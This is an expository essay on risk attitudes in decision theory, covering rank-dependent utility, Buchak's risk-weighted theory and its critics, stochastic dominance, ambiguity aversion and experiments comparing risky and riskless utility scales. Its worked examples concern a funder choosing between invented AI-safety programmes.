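All these calculations take p as known. Laeven and Stadje (2023) extend Quiggin's rule to unknown probabilities. They calculate an option's score under each candidate set of probabilities, add a penalty specific to that set, and judge the option by the lowest total. A high penalty keeps an implausible set from determining the result. This method avoids relying on a single estimate of the probabilities, but someone still has to choose the penalties.

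### Wakker's case for a single outcome scale

Either a curved utility or a weighted probability could explain Ben's answer about the oranges, but doubling the stakes can tell them apart. Suppose he faces an even chance of a value of 4 or 0. If he treats a 50% chance as 35%, he will find the gamble as good as a certain 1.4, exactly twice his earlier 0.7. If his caution comes from an exponential f with k at 0.64, he will find it as good as a certain 0.97 or so.

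The same sensitivity to stakes is a problem for anyone who explains all caution by curvature. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that curved utility cannot fully account for plausible levels of risk aversion. Suppose someone with exponential utility for money is barely unwilling to take an even chance of winning £110 or losing £100. She would then also refuse an even chance of losing £800 or winning any amount, however large. With probability weighting, she can instead value each pound equally and treat a 50% chance of winning as 45%. She then refuses the small bet but accepts an even chance of winning £1,000 or losing £800.

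Wakker would therefore drop the separate u and use one scale of outcomes for gambles, welfare comparisons and tax policy. He compares this scale to mass, which became central to physics only once different ways of measuring it gave the same result. He thinks some of the apparent gaps between v and u come from unstable answers, differences between measurement procedures and distorted probabilities. He adds that a theory with two scales still uses expected utility for risky choices, so the counterexamples to expected utility apply to it too.

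His approach also offers a way to recover the outcome scale from choices. Suppose a coin toss always pays more on heads than on tails. A person says that raising the tails payment from £10 to £20 would exactly make up for cutting the heads payment from £100 to £70, and also for cutting it from £70 to £45. If w is the weight of heads, then:

w · [v(100) − v(70)] = (1 − w) · [v(20) − v(10)] = w · [v(70) − v(45)]

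The steps from 45 to 70 and from 70 to 100 must therefore be equal in value, whatever w is. The analyst learns this without asking about strength of preference or knowing how the person weights probabilities.

This doesn't fully eliminate the distinction between the scales. If someone both weights probabilities and has a curved f, the method measures f(v) instead of v. It measures riskless value only if all the remaining risk attitude is in the probabilities. Wakker proposes that it is, but no one can establish this from the choices alone.

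Wakker admits a weakness in the rule. Suppose a coin toss gives a value of 5 on tails and x on heads, with a = 2. While x is below 5, each extra unit on heads adds 0.75 to the score, but above 5, each extra unit adds only 0.25. The drop occurs even if x rises only from 4.9 to 5.1, and the probability of heads stays the same. Wakker considers this sudden change ad hoc and thinks the rule can at best approximate an ideal one.

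The jump is tiny for rare disasters. If two disasters each have a 1% probability and nothing else is as bad, the worse one has a weight of 1.99% and the other 1.97%, so it hardly matters if an analyst puts them in the wrong order. But it matters a lot if she can't decide whether a common outcome is better or worse than most of the others.

### Buchak's defence

Quiggin proposed his rule to describe how people choose. Buchak uses the same formula but claims that it is rational to choose this way. She starts from the idea that a rational person takes suitable means to her ends. Improving any possible outcome must then count in an option's favour, but Buchak sees no reason why it must count in exact proportion to that outcome's probability. A person also has to decide how far to trade a better guaranteed minimum for a chance of something much better. Averaging is one way to decide, and expected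 utility theory requires it. Buchak calls this requirement global neutrality, and Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* describes it as the target of her objection.

Her central example is a pair of choices that Allais devised. A ticket drawn from 100 determines the prize. The scores in the table use r(p) = p², with values of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Score |
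|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 | 0.9901 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 | 0.02 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.0121 |

These scores rank B above A and C above D, as people typically do. Expected utility cannot produce both preferences. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they make no difference to either comparison. Both choices are then between ten tickets that pay $5 million and eleven that pay $1 million. Buchak argues that the common preferences are still reasonable, because B guarantees $1 million and neither C nor D guarantees anything.

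Buchak also proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than those of expected utility, behaves as if they had a unique set of probabilities, a unique weighting function and an outcome scale that is unique except for its unit and zero. The dispute is therefore about which axioms rationality requires. Expected utility, the case where r(p) = p, also satisfies Buchak's axioms, so she does not claim that everyone should be cautious. She only has to rebut the arguments that expected utility is the only rational rule.

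### The independence axiom

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) divides those arguments into two kinds. Some defend the axioms of expected utility as requirements of rationality, and others appeal to long-run practical benefits.

Rank-dependent utility violates the independence axiom, which implies that if two lotteries are equally good, tossing a coin to decide between them is as good as having either. With a = 2, a certain value of 1 and an even chance of 4 or 0 both score 1, but a coin toss between them scores only 0.75. Wakker proves that someone never prefers the coin toss to the equally good lotteries exactly when their r overweights bad outcomes.

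Defenders of the axiom say it is irrational to let tickets 1 to 89 affect a choice when they pay the same either way. Buchak can answer that these tickets affect what the rest of the gamble contributes, since the other tickets complete a guarantee only in B. The rule does keep a limited form of independence, because changing an outcome that two gambles share never reverses the preference between them as long as the order of outcomes in each gamble stays the same.

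Another response is to accept the preferences but put the risk attitude into the outcomes. For instance, getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing otherwise, because of the regret. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's general method for this multiplies each outcome's value by its weight and divides the result by its probability. In Buchak's three-outcome gamble, the values 3, 5 and 6 become 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expectation is 4.14, which equals the gamble's risk-weighted utility.

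Buchak objects that the best outcome now has the lowest number. Worse, subtracting 3 from all the original values should make no difference, but it changes the new numbers to 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts them in a different order. In her view, the method mixes two attitudes into a number that corresponds to neither. This is a convincing reason to keep value and risk attitude separate, though it does not show that her treatment of risk is rational.

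Pettigrew also argues that expectations estimate outcomes better than risk-weighted scores do. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Each has an expectation of 50, but Buchak's imaginary character Rhoda, who has a = 2, scores each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors for the two bets add up to 6,250 for Rhoda and 5,000 for someone who uses expectations. Buchak replies that having worse estimates in this sense does not mean choosing a dominated option. Easwaran's view supports her reply, because he considers it convenient but inessential to read a score as an estimate of the outcome, and a score that only has to rank options need not be close to the outcome.

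### Plans that do not last

A more practical objection concerns choices made in stages. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2020) argues that preferences like Rhoda's can lead someone to adopt a strategy when another available strategy would be better in every possible state of the world.

Allais's tickets can illustrate this. Suppose Rhoda wins $1 million if the ticket drawn is numbered 1 to 89. If it is numbered 90 to 100, she must choose between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Before the draw, she prefers planning to take the certain million, because that plan amounts to B and planning to gamble amounts to A. But if she reaches the choice, the gamble scores about 1.65 and the certain million only 1, so she abandons her plan and gambles. If she foresees this, she will pay in advance to have the gamble removed. A fee worth 0.005 leaves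 her with 0.995 whatever happens, which is better than A's 0.9901. Yet if she had paid nothing and kept to her plan, she would have had 1 whatever happened.

Buchak maintains that such a person can still be rational over time. She may be resolute and carry out her original plan, so that she doesn't need to pay the fee, or she may be sophisticated, predicting her later choices and planning around them. Briggs denies that sophistication is a defence, since planning around her later choices is what leads her to pay the fee. Resolution avoids that loss, but it requires Rhoda to turn down an option that she prefers by the time she can take it. This is hard for a government or foundation whose decision-makers change between the plan and the later choice.

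Briggs adds that Rhoda cannot simplify her decisions by scoring one stage at a time. If she scores the later gamble at 1.65 and treats this number as an outcome of the draw, she gets about 1.008 for the whole plan, but the correct score is 0.9901. She would wrongly conclude that the plan to gamble is better than a certain million. With expected utility, scoring in stages always gives the same result as scoring the whole plan at once. Buchak accepts that her theory has practical disadvantages but thinks Rhoda can still simplify her problems in natural ways.

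### Background risk and repeated choices

Since the rule doesn't allow the parts of a decision to be scored separately, its results also depend on how much of the future an analyst includes. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that the million in gamble B is not a final outcome, because the winner's other plans may still go well or badly. When they include this background risk in one natural way, Buchak's model implies risk-seeking preferences about Allais's gambles instead of risk-averse ones. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends her treatment of the example, and Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, raise technical and philosophical problems with both of her replies.

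Repeated bets create a similar difficulty. With a = 2, an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1 scores −0.25, so Rhoda refuses it. But a package of 100 independent bets of this kind scores about 41.5 against an expectation of 50, and the chance that it loses overall is less than one in a thousand. Rhoda turns down all 100 if she considers each bet alone, and so misses a gain that is nearly certain. Considering them together makes her behave almost like someone who maximizes expected value, and then the rule no longer explains the everyday caution that made it attractive.

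Rhoda can answer that the package is safer than a single bet, so it makes sense to treat them differently. A funder with a hundred small, independent grants could likewise be cautious about the whole portfolio and still accept a high risk of failure in each grant. But this averaging depends on the grants being independent, so it does not work for an AI catastrophe that would damage every project at once. Human extinction would also leave no later bets to make up the loss.

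## When the two scales rank options alike and when they do not

Under some conditions, expected v, expected u and the rank-dependent score all put the options in the same order, so an analyst can rank them without knowing anyone's attitude to risk or agreeing on k or a. But these conditions do not determine how much it is worth paying for an option.

### Conditions for agreement

The simplest case is certainty, where each option leads to one known outcome. Here u and v rank the options alike because f is increasing, and the rank-dependent score is v. Abbas (2010) points out in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that such a choice requires only an ordering of the outcomes, not a utility function.

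The scales also agree when k = 0, because u and v then differ only in their unit and zero point, which cannot change a ranking by expectation. A rank-dependent score with a = 1 equals the expectation of v, so it also gives the same ranking.

First-order stochastic dominance, the kind that weighting single probabilities can violate, is more useful, because it produces agreement whatever the risk attitude. To see why, list the possible outcomes from worst to best and let G₂, G₃ and so on be the chances of getting at least the second-worst outcome, at least the third-worst, and so on up to the best. With n outcomes, expected utility is:

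f(v₁) + G₂ · [f(v₂) − f(v₁)] + … + Gₙ · [f(vₙ) − f(vₙ₋₁)]

Every bracket is positive because f is increasing. The dominant option's chances are at least as high throughout and higher somewhere, so its total is higher. Replacing f(v) with v proves the same for expected value. Replacing each G with r(G), and each bracket with the corresponding step in v, proves it for rank-dependent utility. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) use this agreement as the definition of dominance, so one gamble dominates another if every increasing function has at least as high an expectation under it.

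The fourth condition is a special case of dominance. If two options can lead only to the same two outcomes, the one with the higher chance of the better outcome dominates. *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions* (Klimack, 2002) lists this among the axioms of expected utility, under the name monotonicity. People often describe AI risk as having two possible outcomes, extinction or one good future. If two safety measures only shift probability between those outcomes, a risk-averse funder and a risk-neutral one will both prefer the measure that reduces the chance of extinction more.

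But the argument applies only if both measures have the same two possible outcomes. If one measure delays useful technology by ten years and the other does not, the futures without extinction differ in value, so there are at least three outcomes.

### One ranking, several prices

Suppose that catastrophe has a value of 0, a good future has a value of 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A safety measure would cut that chance to 9%. Everyone prefers 9% to 10%, but the measure also lowers the value of the good future by s points, perhaps because people get the benefits of AI later. If f(0) = 0, the largest sacrifice worth making satisfies:

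0.90 · f(100) = 0.91 · f(100 − s)

The largest worthwhile sacrifice s is 1.10 at k = 0, 1.87 at k = 0.01 and 3.39 at k = 0.02. An analyst who weights probabilities with a = 2 would accept a sacrifice of up to 2.19. A measure that sacrifices two points is therefore worthwhile for this analyst and for one with k = 0.02, but not for those with k = 0 or k = 0.01, although all four agree about how good every outcome is.

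The largest acceptable loss of value in the good future rises with k because a higher k makes f flatter near the top. The good future has to keep 0.90/0.91, or about 98.9%, of its utility, and when f is flatter, its value can fall further before its utility falls by about 1.1%.

*The Value of Risk Reduction* (Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2013) shows that more risk-averse people do not always pay more for prevention when they must also bear its cost if the bad event happens anyway. The table adds this case, in which the measure lowers the value of both futures by s.

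| k | Largest s if the cost falls only on the good future | Largest s if the cost falls on both futures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.87 | 1.48 |
| 0.02 | 3.39 | 1.99 |
| 0.05 | 19.3 | 1.97 |
| 0.10 | 54.9 | 1.05 |

In the right-hand column the price rises and then falls. At k = 0.10 it is nearly back to where it started.

Crainich and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximate formula. Let p be the chance of the bad outcome and L the gap between the outcomes. With an exponential f, the price of a small cut in p, per unit of probability, is roughly:

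L · [1 + (½ − p) · L · k] / [1 + ½ · p(1 − p) · L² · k²]

The numerator reflects the benefit of prevention. When p is below one half, reducing it also narrows the spread of outcomes, which a risk-averse person prefers. The denominator reflects the utility lost from being worse off in the bad outcome, where each lost point matters most. The denominator grows with the square of k, so it eventually outweighs the numerator. The approximation is too rough to reproduce the table at stakes this large, but it shows why the price starts to fall.

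Similarly, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt find in *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk* that greater aversion to financial risk can raise what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, but that its effect is ambiguous under many plausible assumptions.

Which column suits AI safety depends on the catastrophe and on what the investment delays or displaces. The left-hand column is the better guide if the catastrophe is extinction and the investment delays later benefits, because extinction would have destroyed those benefits anyway. The right-hand column is more suitable if the money would otherwise have paid for preparations for a disaster that people could survive.

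### The tail programme and the broad programme

Real choices often involve more than two outcomes and no dominant option. The following example and its numbers are invented. A funder can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. There are three possible outcomes: catastrophe, an impaired world in which humanity survives but AI has done lasting damage, and a good world. The tail programme reduces the chance of catastrophe, while the broad programme makes a good world more likely without affecting that chance.

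| Option | Catastrophe (v = 0) | Impaired world (v = 60) | Good world (v = 100) | Expected v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 78.0 |
| Tail programme | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 80.4 |
| Broad programme | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 82.0 |

Both programmes dominate doing nothing, so no attitude to risk could justify refusing either one if it were free. Neither dominates the other, because the tail programme is more likely to avoid catastrophe (94% against 90%), while the broad programme is more likely to lead to a good world (70% against 60%).

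The broad programme raises expected value more than the tail programme does. The tail programme shifts four percentage points of probability to an outcome worth 60 more, a gain of 2.4. The broad programme shifts ten percentage points to an outcome worth 40 more, a gain of 4.0.

If catastrophe has utility 0, a good world has utility 1 and the impaired world has utility m, the tail programme adds 0.04 · m to expected utility and the broad programme adds 0.10 · (1 − m). The tail programme is better if m is above 5/7, or about 0.714. This holds for any increasing f, so the funder only needs to decide whether the impaired world for certain is better than a 71.4% chance of a good world and a 28.6% chance of catastrophe. If it is, the funder should choose the tail programme.

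With the exponential form of f, the switching point is k ≈ 0.010, where m reaches 5/7. The table gives the certainty equivalents for k on either side of this point.

| k | Tail programme | Broad programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| 0.02 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| 0.03 | 64.1 | 59.5 |

These values of k look small only because v runs from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the switching point would be about 1. The parameter k is easier to interpret through a gamble with an even chance of catastrophe or a good world. A risk-neutral person finds this gamble as good as a certain 50, a person with k = 0.01 finds it as good as a certain 38, and a person with k = 0.02 finds it as good as a certain 28. The switching point therefore requires definite caution, but far less than judging options only by their worst case.

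The analyst can instead put the caution into the probabilities. The rank-dependent scores are then:

Tail programme: 60 · 0.94^a + 40 · 0.60^a

Broad programme: 60 · 0.90^a + 40 · 0.70^a

At a = 2 the scores are 67.4 and 68.2, so the broad programme is still ahead. The scores are equal at an a of about 2.47, just below the limit of about 2.6 that follows from Buchak's suggestion. By that standard both choices are reasonable, but only someone whose a is close to the limit would choose the tail programme.

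Someone with a = 2 values an even chance of catastrophe or a good world the same as a certain 25. She is more cautious on that question than someone with k = 0.02, yet she chooses the broad programme and he chooses the tail programme. Setting k = 0.02 shrinks the step from an impaired world to a good one from 40% of the whole scale to 19%. Setting a = 2 squares the probabilities instead, which leaves the step at 40% and raises the weight of a good world from 0.36 to 0.49 as its probability goes from 0.60 to 0.70. The broad programme's ten-point improvement therefore counts as 13 points and adds 13% of 40, or 5.2. The tail programme's four-point cut in catastrophe counts as 7.4 points and adds 7.4% of 60, or only 4.4. An analyst cannot safely advise someone on these programmes using only their answer to one even-chance question.

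### What exactly is in dispute

A small change to the tail programme would end the disagreement among risk-averse people. Suppose it also raised the chance of a good world to 64%, leaving 30% for an impaired world and 6% for catastrophe. Its expected value would then be 82.0, the same as the broad programme's. Compared with the broad programme, the chance of a good world would be six points lower, the chance of catastrophe four points lower and the chance of an impaired world ten points higher. These differences cancel out in v because an impaired world scores 60% of the way from catastrophe to a good world. If f bends downwards, f(60) is more than 60% of the way from f(0) to f(100), so the improved tail programme ranks higher under f for every positive k.

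The improved programme has second-order stochastic dominance over the alternative. As Pomatto and colleagues define it, this means that every increasing, concave function of v (one that never gets steeper as v rises) has at least as high an expectation under the dominant gamble as under the other. Rank-dependent utility with a above 1 ranks the pair the same way (at a = 2 the scores are 69.4 and 68.2). The original tail programme's expected value is 1.6 points too low for dominance, so the disagreement is about whether its safer spread of outcomes makes up for that shortfall.

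The choice is equally sensitive to v. If the funder scored an impaired world at 72 instead of 60, the tail programme would gain 2.88 and the broad programme 2.80, so a risk-neutral funder would pick the tail programme. A twelve-point error in one score therefore has much the same effect as raising k from 0 to slightly above 0.01. As with Clara's lotteries, one cannot tell from the choice alone whether a foundation's staff dislike risk or merely think an impaired world would be fairly good. It makes sense for the staff to check the middle outcome's score before debating k.

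### Why a small funder faces the same choice

A small foundation may think that risk attitudes matter only for governments and large laboratories, and that it can simply maximize expected value because its own grants barely affect the world.

Pomatto and colleagues recall that anyone who maximizes expected utility is nearly risk neutral when choosing among sufficiently small gambles. If all the payoffs of a gamble are multiplied by a small number t, the certainty equivalent is t times the original average payoff plus a correction that shrinks with t squared. At k = 0.02, an even chance of 0 or 100 is only as good as a certain 28, just over half its average, while an even chance of 0 or 1 is as good as a certain 0.4975, almost exactly its average.

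That result applies when the outcomes differ only slightly in value. A small grant changes the probabilities only slightly, but extinction remains just as bad. Suppose the foundation can afford a thousandth of either programme. It can cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.996%, or raise the chance of a good world from 60% to 60.01%. The gains in expected utility are 0.00004 · m and 0.0001 · (1 − m). Both are a thousand times smaller than before, so the tail programme is still better only if m exceeds 5/7 and k exceeds about 0.010. At k = 0.02, the small tail grant is worth 0.0051 points and the small broad grant 0.0031. By expected value, the tail grant is worth 0.0024 points and the broad grant 0.0040.

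Under rank-dependent utility, the switching point depends slightly on the size of the grant because r is curved. It is about 2.26 for very small grants and 2.47 for the full programmes. The tail programme is therefore slightly easier to justify when the grant is small, but the risk attitude still matters.

A more sophisticated argument for letting a small funder follow expected value relies on background uncertainty. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) considers people who care about the total amount of value in the world but are very uncertain about most of it, which their choices don't affect. Tarsney shows that enough of this background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant, so every risk attitude favours it. Pomatto and colleagues separately prove that whenever one gamble has a higher expectation than another, adding some independent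 background risk to both makes the first stochastically dominant.

Of two gambles, the one with the higher expectation has, on average over all levels of value, a better chance of reaching a given level. It may have a worse chance at some levels, but its advantage at others outweighs this. Adding a widely spread background risk averages these differences across levels, so that the gamble has a better chance at every level. The background risk must have heavy tails, meaning that extreme results are more likely than under a normal distribution, but its size can be ordinary. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, Pomatto and colleagues find that a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make accepting the bet dominate refusing it.

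Since the broad programme has the higher expected value, some background of this kind would make it dominant. But the theorem requires the background to be independent of the outcome and to add to it. An AI catastrophe would remove much of what makes up the background for most human purposes, so the two are not independent. The argument is more plausible for a funder who also counts value that no catastrophe on Earth could affect, such as value elsewhere in the universe. Even then, Tarsney shows that dominance is harder to get when an option's advantage depends on tiny probabilities of extreme payoffs. He regards this as a strength of his theory, because it lets people decline tiny chances of astronomical payoffs.

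Exponential utility does not support the argument. With an independent, additive background, the expectation of e^(−k · total) is the expectation of e^(−k · option) times the expectation of e^(−k · background). The background factor is the same for both programmes, so it cancels and the switching point stays at 0.010. A background with tails heavy enough to create dominance against this ranking would make that factor infinite, and expected utility could then no longer compare the programmes.

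A funder might also be risk-averse about the difference it makes instead of about how the world turns out, which is a different problem.

### Uncertainty about whether a programme works

The example so far assumes that the tail programme cuts the chance of catastrophe by exactly four percentage points, but a real funder would probably not know the exact figure. Suppose another version of the programme has an even chance of cutting it by eight points or doing nothing. Many funders would consider this version riskier and want some compensation for the added risk.

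Neither expected v nor expected u requires any compensation. In the uncertain version, the chance of catastrophe is either 2% or 10%, which averages to 6%, the same as in the certain version. The average chances of the other two outcomes also match those in the certain version. Expected utility depends only on these overall probabilities, however curved f is. One of the axioms Klimack sets out, the reduction of compound lotteries, requires a person to be indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries and a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

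At k = 0.02, the programme's certainty equivalent is 76.7 if it works and 65.2 if it doesn't. These average 70.9, slightly more than the certain version's 70.6, so an analyst who averages certainty equivalents will wrongly conclude that the uncertain version is better. She should average the utilities, then convert that average back to a certainty equivalent. For rank-dependent scores, she must start from the overall probabilities, as in Rhoda's case, and the two versions then score alike.

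The equivalence also assumes that the funder must commit before learning whether the programme works. If a pilot study could reveal this first, a funder maximising expected value would choose the tail programme if it worked (82.8) and the broad programme if it didn't (82.0). The average is 82.4, which is 0.4 points more than the funder could get without the pilot. A pilot would add nothing for the certain version, because its effect is already known. Uncertainty about a programme's effectiveness can therefore count in its favour when funders can test it before committing.

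### When the probabilities are unknown

A funder may object that the even chance in this example is fictional, because the experts may not know how likely the programme is to work. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not, goes back at least to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. Savage's 1954 theory removed the distinction by treating people as if they always had a single set of probabilities in mind. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this assumption in 1961 with thought experiments.

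In the best known of these, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black has a probability below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black has a probability above one third. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Both preferred bets have known chances of winning, and economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, since every bet has the same prize.

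Under ambiguity aversion, the two versions of the tail programme are no longer equivalent. One simple ambiguity-averse rule scores each option by its expected utility under the least favourable hypothesis. At k = 0.02, with catastrophe at 0 and a good world at 1, the broad programme has an expected utility of 0.862 and the certain tail programme has 0.875. The uncertain version has 0.907 if it works and 0.842 if it doesn't, so it scores 0.842, the same as doing nothing. A funder using this rule would choose the certain tail programme over the broad one, but the broad one over the uncertain version.

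A less extreme alternative to the worst-case rule is to calculate expected utility under each hypothesis, then average the results after applying a concave function that makes low ones count for more. In this example, the "no effect" hypothesis would need a weight of about 70%, instead of 50%, for the broad programme to overtake the uncertain tail programme.

Ambiguity aversion also gives funders a reason to spread their money. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, subjects divide their wealth among three assets and can avoid all exposure to the unknown probabilities by holding equal amounts of two of them. Suppose that dangerous behaviour in AI systems has one of two causes, and that each of two safety projects would cut the risk by eight points, but only if a different one of those causes is the real one. If the effects are proportional to spending, a funder who splits the budget gets a four-point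 cut either way. A funder who maximises expected utility and thinks the two causes equally likely would see no advantage in splitting over backing one project, but an ambiguity-averse funder would strictly prefer to split.

Ambiguity aversion can also favour the tail programme. Suppose the funder knows that the programme removes 40% of the risk of catastrophe but does not know whether that risk is 2% or 18%. The chance of a good world is the same as before, and the impaired world has the remaining probability. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the expected values are still 80.4 for the tail programme and 82.0 for the broad one. If the risk is 18%, they are 77.5 and 77.2, so a funder who follows the worst-case rule would choose the tail programme even at k = 0.

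*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 models that combine the economy and the climate. Given uncertainty about the damage from warming and about future growth and emissions, cutting emissions too much is less regrettable than cutting them too little. So the robust policy cuts emissions quickly to avoid the combination of high emissions and high damages. The main unknown there, as in the last example, is the size of the threat. When the main unknown is whether the remedy works, the same aversion to ambiguity can favour a measure with more predictable benefits. AI safety funders usually face both unknowns at once, and their answer also depends on which hypotheses they take seriously enough to include.

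## What measurements of the two scales have found

If u and v are the same scale, measuring both in the same person should give the same curve. In an experiment published in 1985, the two curves coincided in only three of 29 cases. Ten others showed relative risk aversion, and the remaining 16 showed neither pattern. A person's relative risk attitude also differed between attributes of the outcomes, which casts doubt on Dyer and Sarin's conjecture that it stays the same within a role.

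### Farmers who liked risk more than expected

A much larger field study, Smidts's *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (1997), measured both scales in two consecutive years for 253 Dutch farmers facing uncertain prices. A straight line between v and u fitted the answers badly, and an exponential curve fitted better. Bell and Raiffa had predicted an exponential curve, with each farmer's k the same at every price level.

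The sign of k is more surprising, because it indicates that most of the farmers were relatively risk seeking. They minded uncertain prices less than the value they put on certain prices would suggest. The farmers also differed considerably in both the direction and the strength of their attitudes.

Smidts found no statistically significant change in these attitudes between the two years, but the two years' measurements were only weakly correlated. The average can stay the same while individual farmers' attitudes change in opposite directions, or while measurement error changes how the farmers rank. In either case, a farmer's k from one interview poorly predicts his k a year later.

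### Four measurements of one curve

Abdellaoui and colleagues explain the gap between u and v differently. They point out that the classical studies of the two scales always assumed expected utility when analysing choices between lotteries. But different lottery methods often give different utilities for the same person, and earlier researchers had found these differences to be as large as those between u and v. So a gap between a lottery-based scale and v might arise only because expected utility describes the lottery choices badly.

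To test this, they interviewed 47 economics students in Cachan, near Paris, about hypothetical sums in French francs (about six to the dollar). They measured utility in four ways. All 47 students answered the questions for the first two, and 34 answered those for the other two.

- *Trade-offs between gambles.* One gamble gave a one-third chance of FF 5,000 and otherwise FF 2,000. The other gave a one-third chance of a larger sum and otherwise FF 1,000. Each student chose the larger sum that made the gambles equally good, on average FF 8,048. This sum then replaced the 5,000 in the next question, and so on for six steps. As in Wakker's coin-toss questions, the steps are equal in utility however a student weights probabilities.
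- *Strength of preference.* These questions involved no gambles. Students gave the sum that made the next step up feel as large as the step from FF 5,000 to their own first answer, and again continued to a sixth step.
- *Certain sums for one-third chances.* Students stated the certain sum that was as good as a one-third chance of their own top sum from the trade-off questions and otherwise FF 5,000, and then answered similar questions for parts of that range.
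- *Certain sums for two-thirds chances.* These questions were the same except that the better outcome had a probability of two thirds.

The trade-off and strength-of-preference methods gave similar curves. After six steps, the average sum was FF 26,810 by trade-offs and FF 30,161 by strength of preference. The strength-of-preference sums were higher at every step where the two could differ, but the differences were never statistically significant (p-values between 0.12 and 0.21).

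Answers to the one-third questions were consistent with both. Under expected utility, a one-third chance of the top sum should be as good as the second sum on a student's trade-off ladder, which averaged FF 11,002. The certain sum that students judged as good as that chance averaged FF 10,011, and the difference was again not significant.

The two-thirds questions gave a different result. By the same reasoning, the certain sum should have matched the fourth sum on the ladder, which averaged FF 18,023, but it averaged only FF 13,329, a highly significant difference. An analyst who relied on expected utility would therefore have concluded that the students' utility for money was much more curved than the other methods suggested.

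Abdellaoui and colleagues then corrected for probability weighting. Earlier experiments had found that people, on average, treat a one-third chance as about one third but a two-thirds chance as about 51%. The one-third answers therefore needed no correction. In the two-thirds questions, the certain sum has a utility of 0.51 instead of 0.67, which corresponds to roughly FF 14,500 on the average ladder. The remaining gap was no longer significant.

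The researchers fitted a power function to each student's answers, and the table gives the median exponent. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and lower exponents give more curvature.

| Method | Median exponent |
|---|---|
| Trade-offs between gambles | 0.77 |
| Strength of preference | 0.64 |
| One-third chances | 0.88 |
| Two-thirds chances, assuming expected utility | −0.33 |
| Two-thirds chances, corrected for weighting | 0.77 |

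This result is more credible because the researchers took the correction from other experiments instead of adjusting it to make their four curves match. But this also means that they never measured how these students weighted probabilities, and they acknowledge that a single weighting function for everyone is an approximation.

The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the scales are equal, especially with so few students. The study could detect a discrepancy as large as the one in the two-thirds questions, but it might have missed a smaller one. It also compared only group averages, because the tests on individuals gave no significant results. Many students might therefore have two scales that differ in opposite directions, so that the differences cancel out in the average.

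The close match between the trade-off and strength-of-preference methods is also less impressive than it looks, because both started from the same first step, and Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people answer trade-off questions partly by sensing how large a step feels. The researchers added the certain-sum questions to check that students weren't simply using one rule of thumb for both methods.

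### How the choice of question can create a risk attitude

The two-thirds result shows that estimating k from a few lottery questions can mislead. Suppose a funder has a straight f and weights probabilities as the average person does. On a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), she finds a two-thirds chance of 1, and otherwise 0, as good as a certain 0.51. An analyst who assumes expected utility will infer a k of about 1.3 from this answer. If he asks about a one-third chance instead, he will infer a k of about zero.

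The recommendation switches between the tail programme and the broad programme at a k of about 1 on this scale. The analyst would therefore recommend the tail programme after the two-thirds question and the broad programme after the one-third question, even though the funder's preferences are the same.

With her own weights, the tail programme comes out ahead. A formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 gives almost exactly the weights that Abdellaoui and colleagues used for one third and two thirds. It scores the tail programme at 65.4 and the broad one at 64.1. The function is steep near certainty and flatter in the middle, so cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6% counts as 6.2 points, while raising the chance of a good world from 60% to 70% counts as only 6.0. The broad programme came out ahead with r(p) = p², so the result depends on the shape of the weighting function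 as well as the amount of caution.

### Migraines and the effect of wording

Abdellaoui and colleagues cite an earlier health study in support of their result. Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999), in *The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities*, compared people's answers to questions about gambles with their direct judgements of differences between outcomes. The outcomes were different amounts of time with migraine.

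Stalmeier and Bezembinder found that the two scales still differed sharply after they corrected the gamble answers for probability weighting. They suspected that the two kinds of question led people to see the same outcomes as gains in one case and losses in the other. Once they made the frames the same, the utility functions were identical, so the study supports the one-scale view only when both kinds of question frame the outcomes the same way.

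The samples were tiny, with eight people in the analysis that found a difference and seven in the one that did not. But if the explanation is right, an analyst must correct for both framing and probability weighting before treating a gap between u and v as a risk attitude. A laboratory head who thinks of a safety measure as preventing deaths may give different answers from one who thinks of it as saving lives, even if they agree about the value of every outcome.

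### One scale or two

These experiments support two readings. One is that people have one scale for certain outcomes and another for gambles, and f is a real feature of their preferences. The other, which is close to Wakker's view, is that people have a single scale of outcomes and distort the probabilities.

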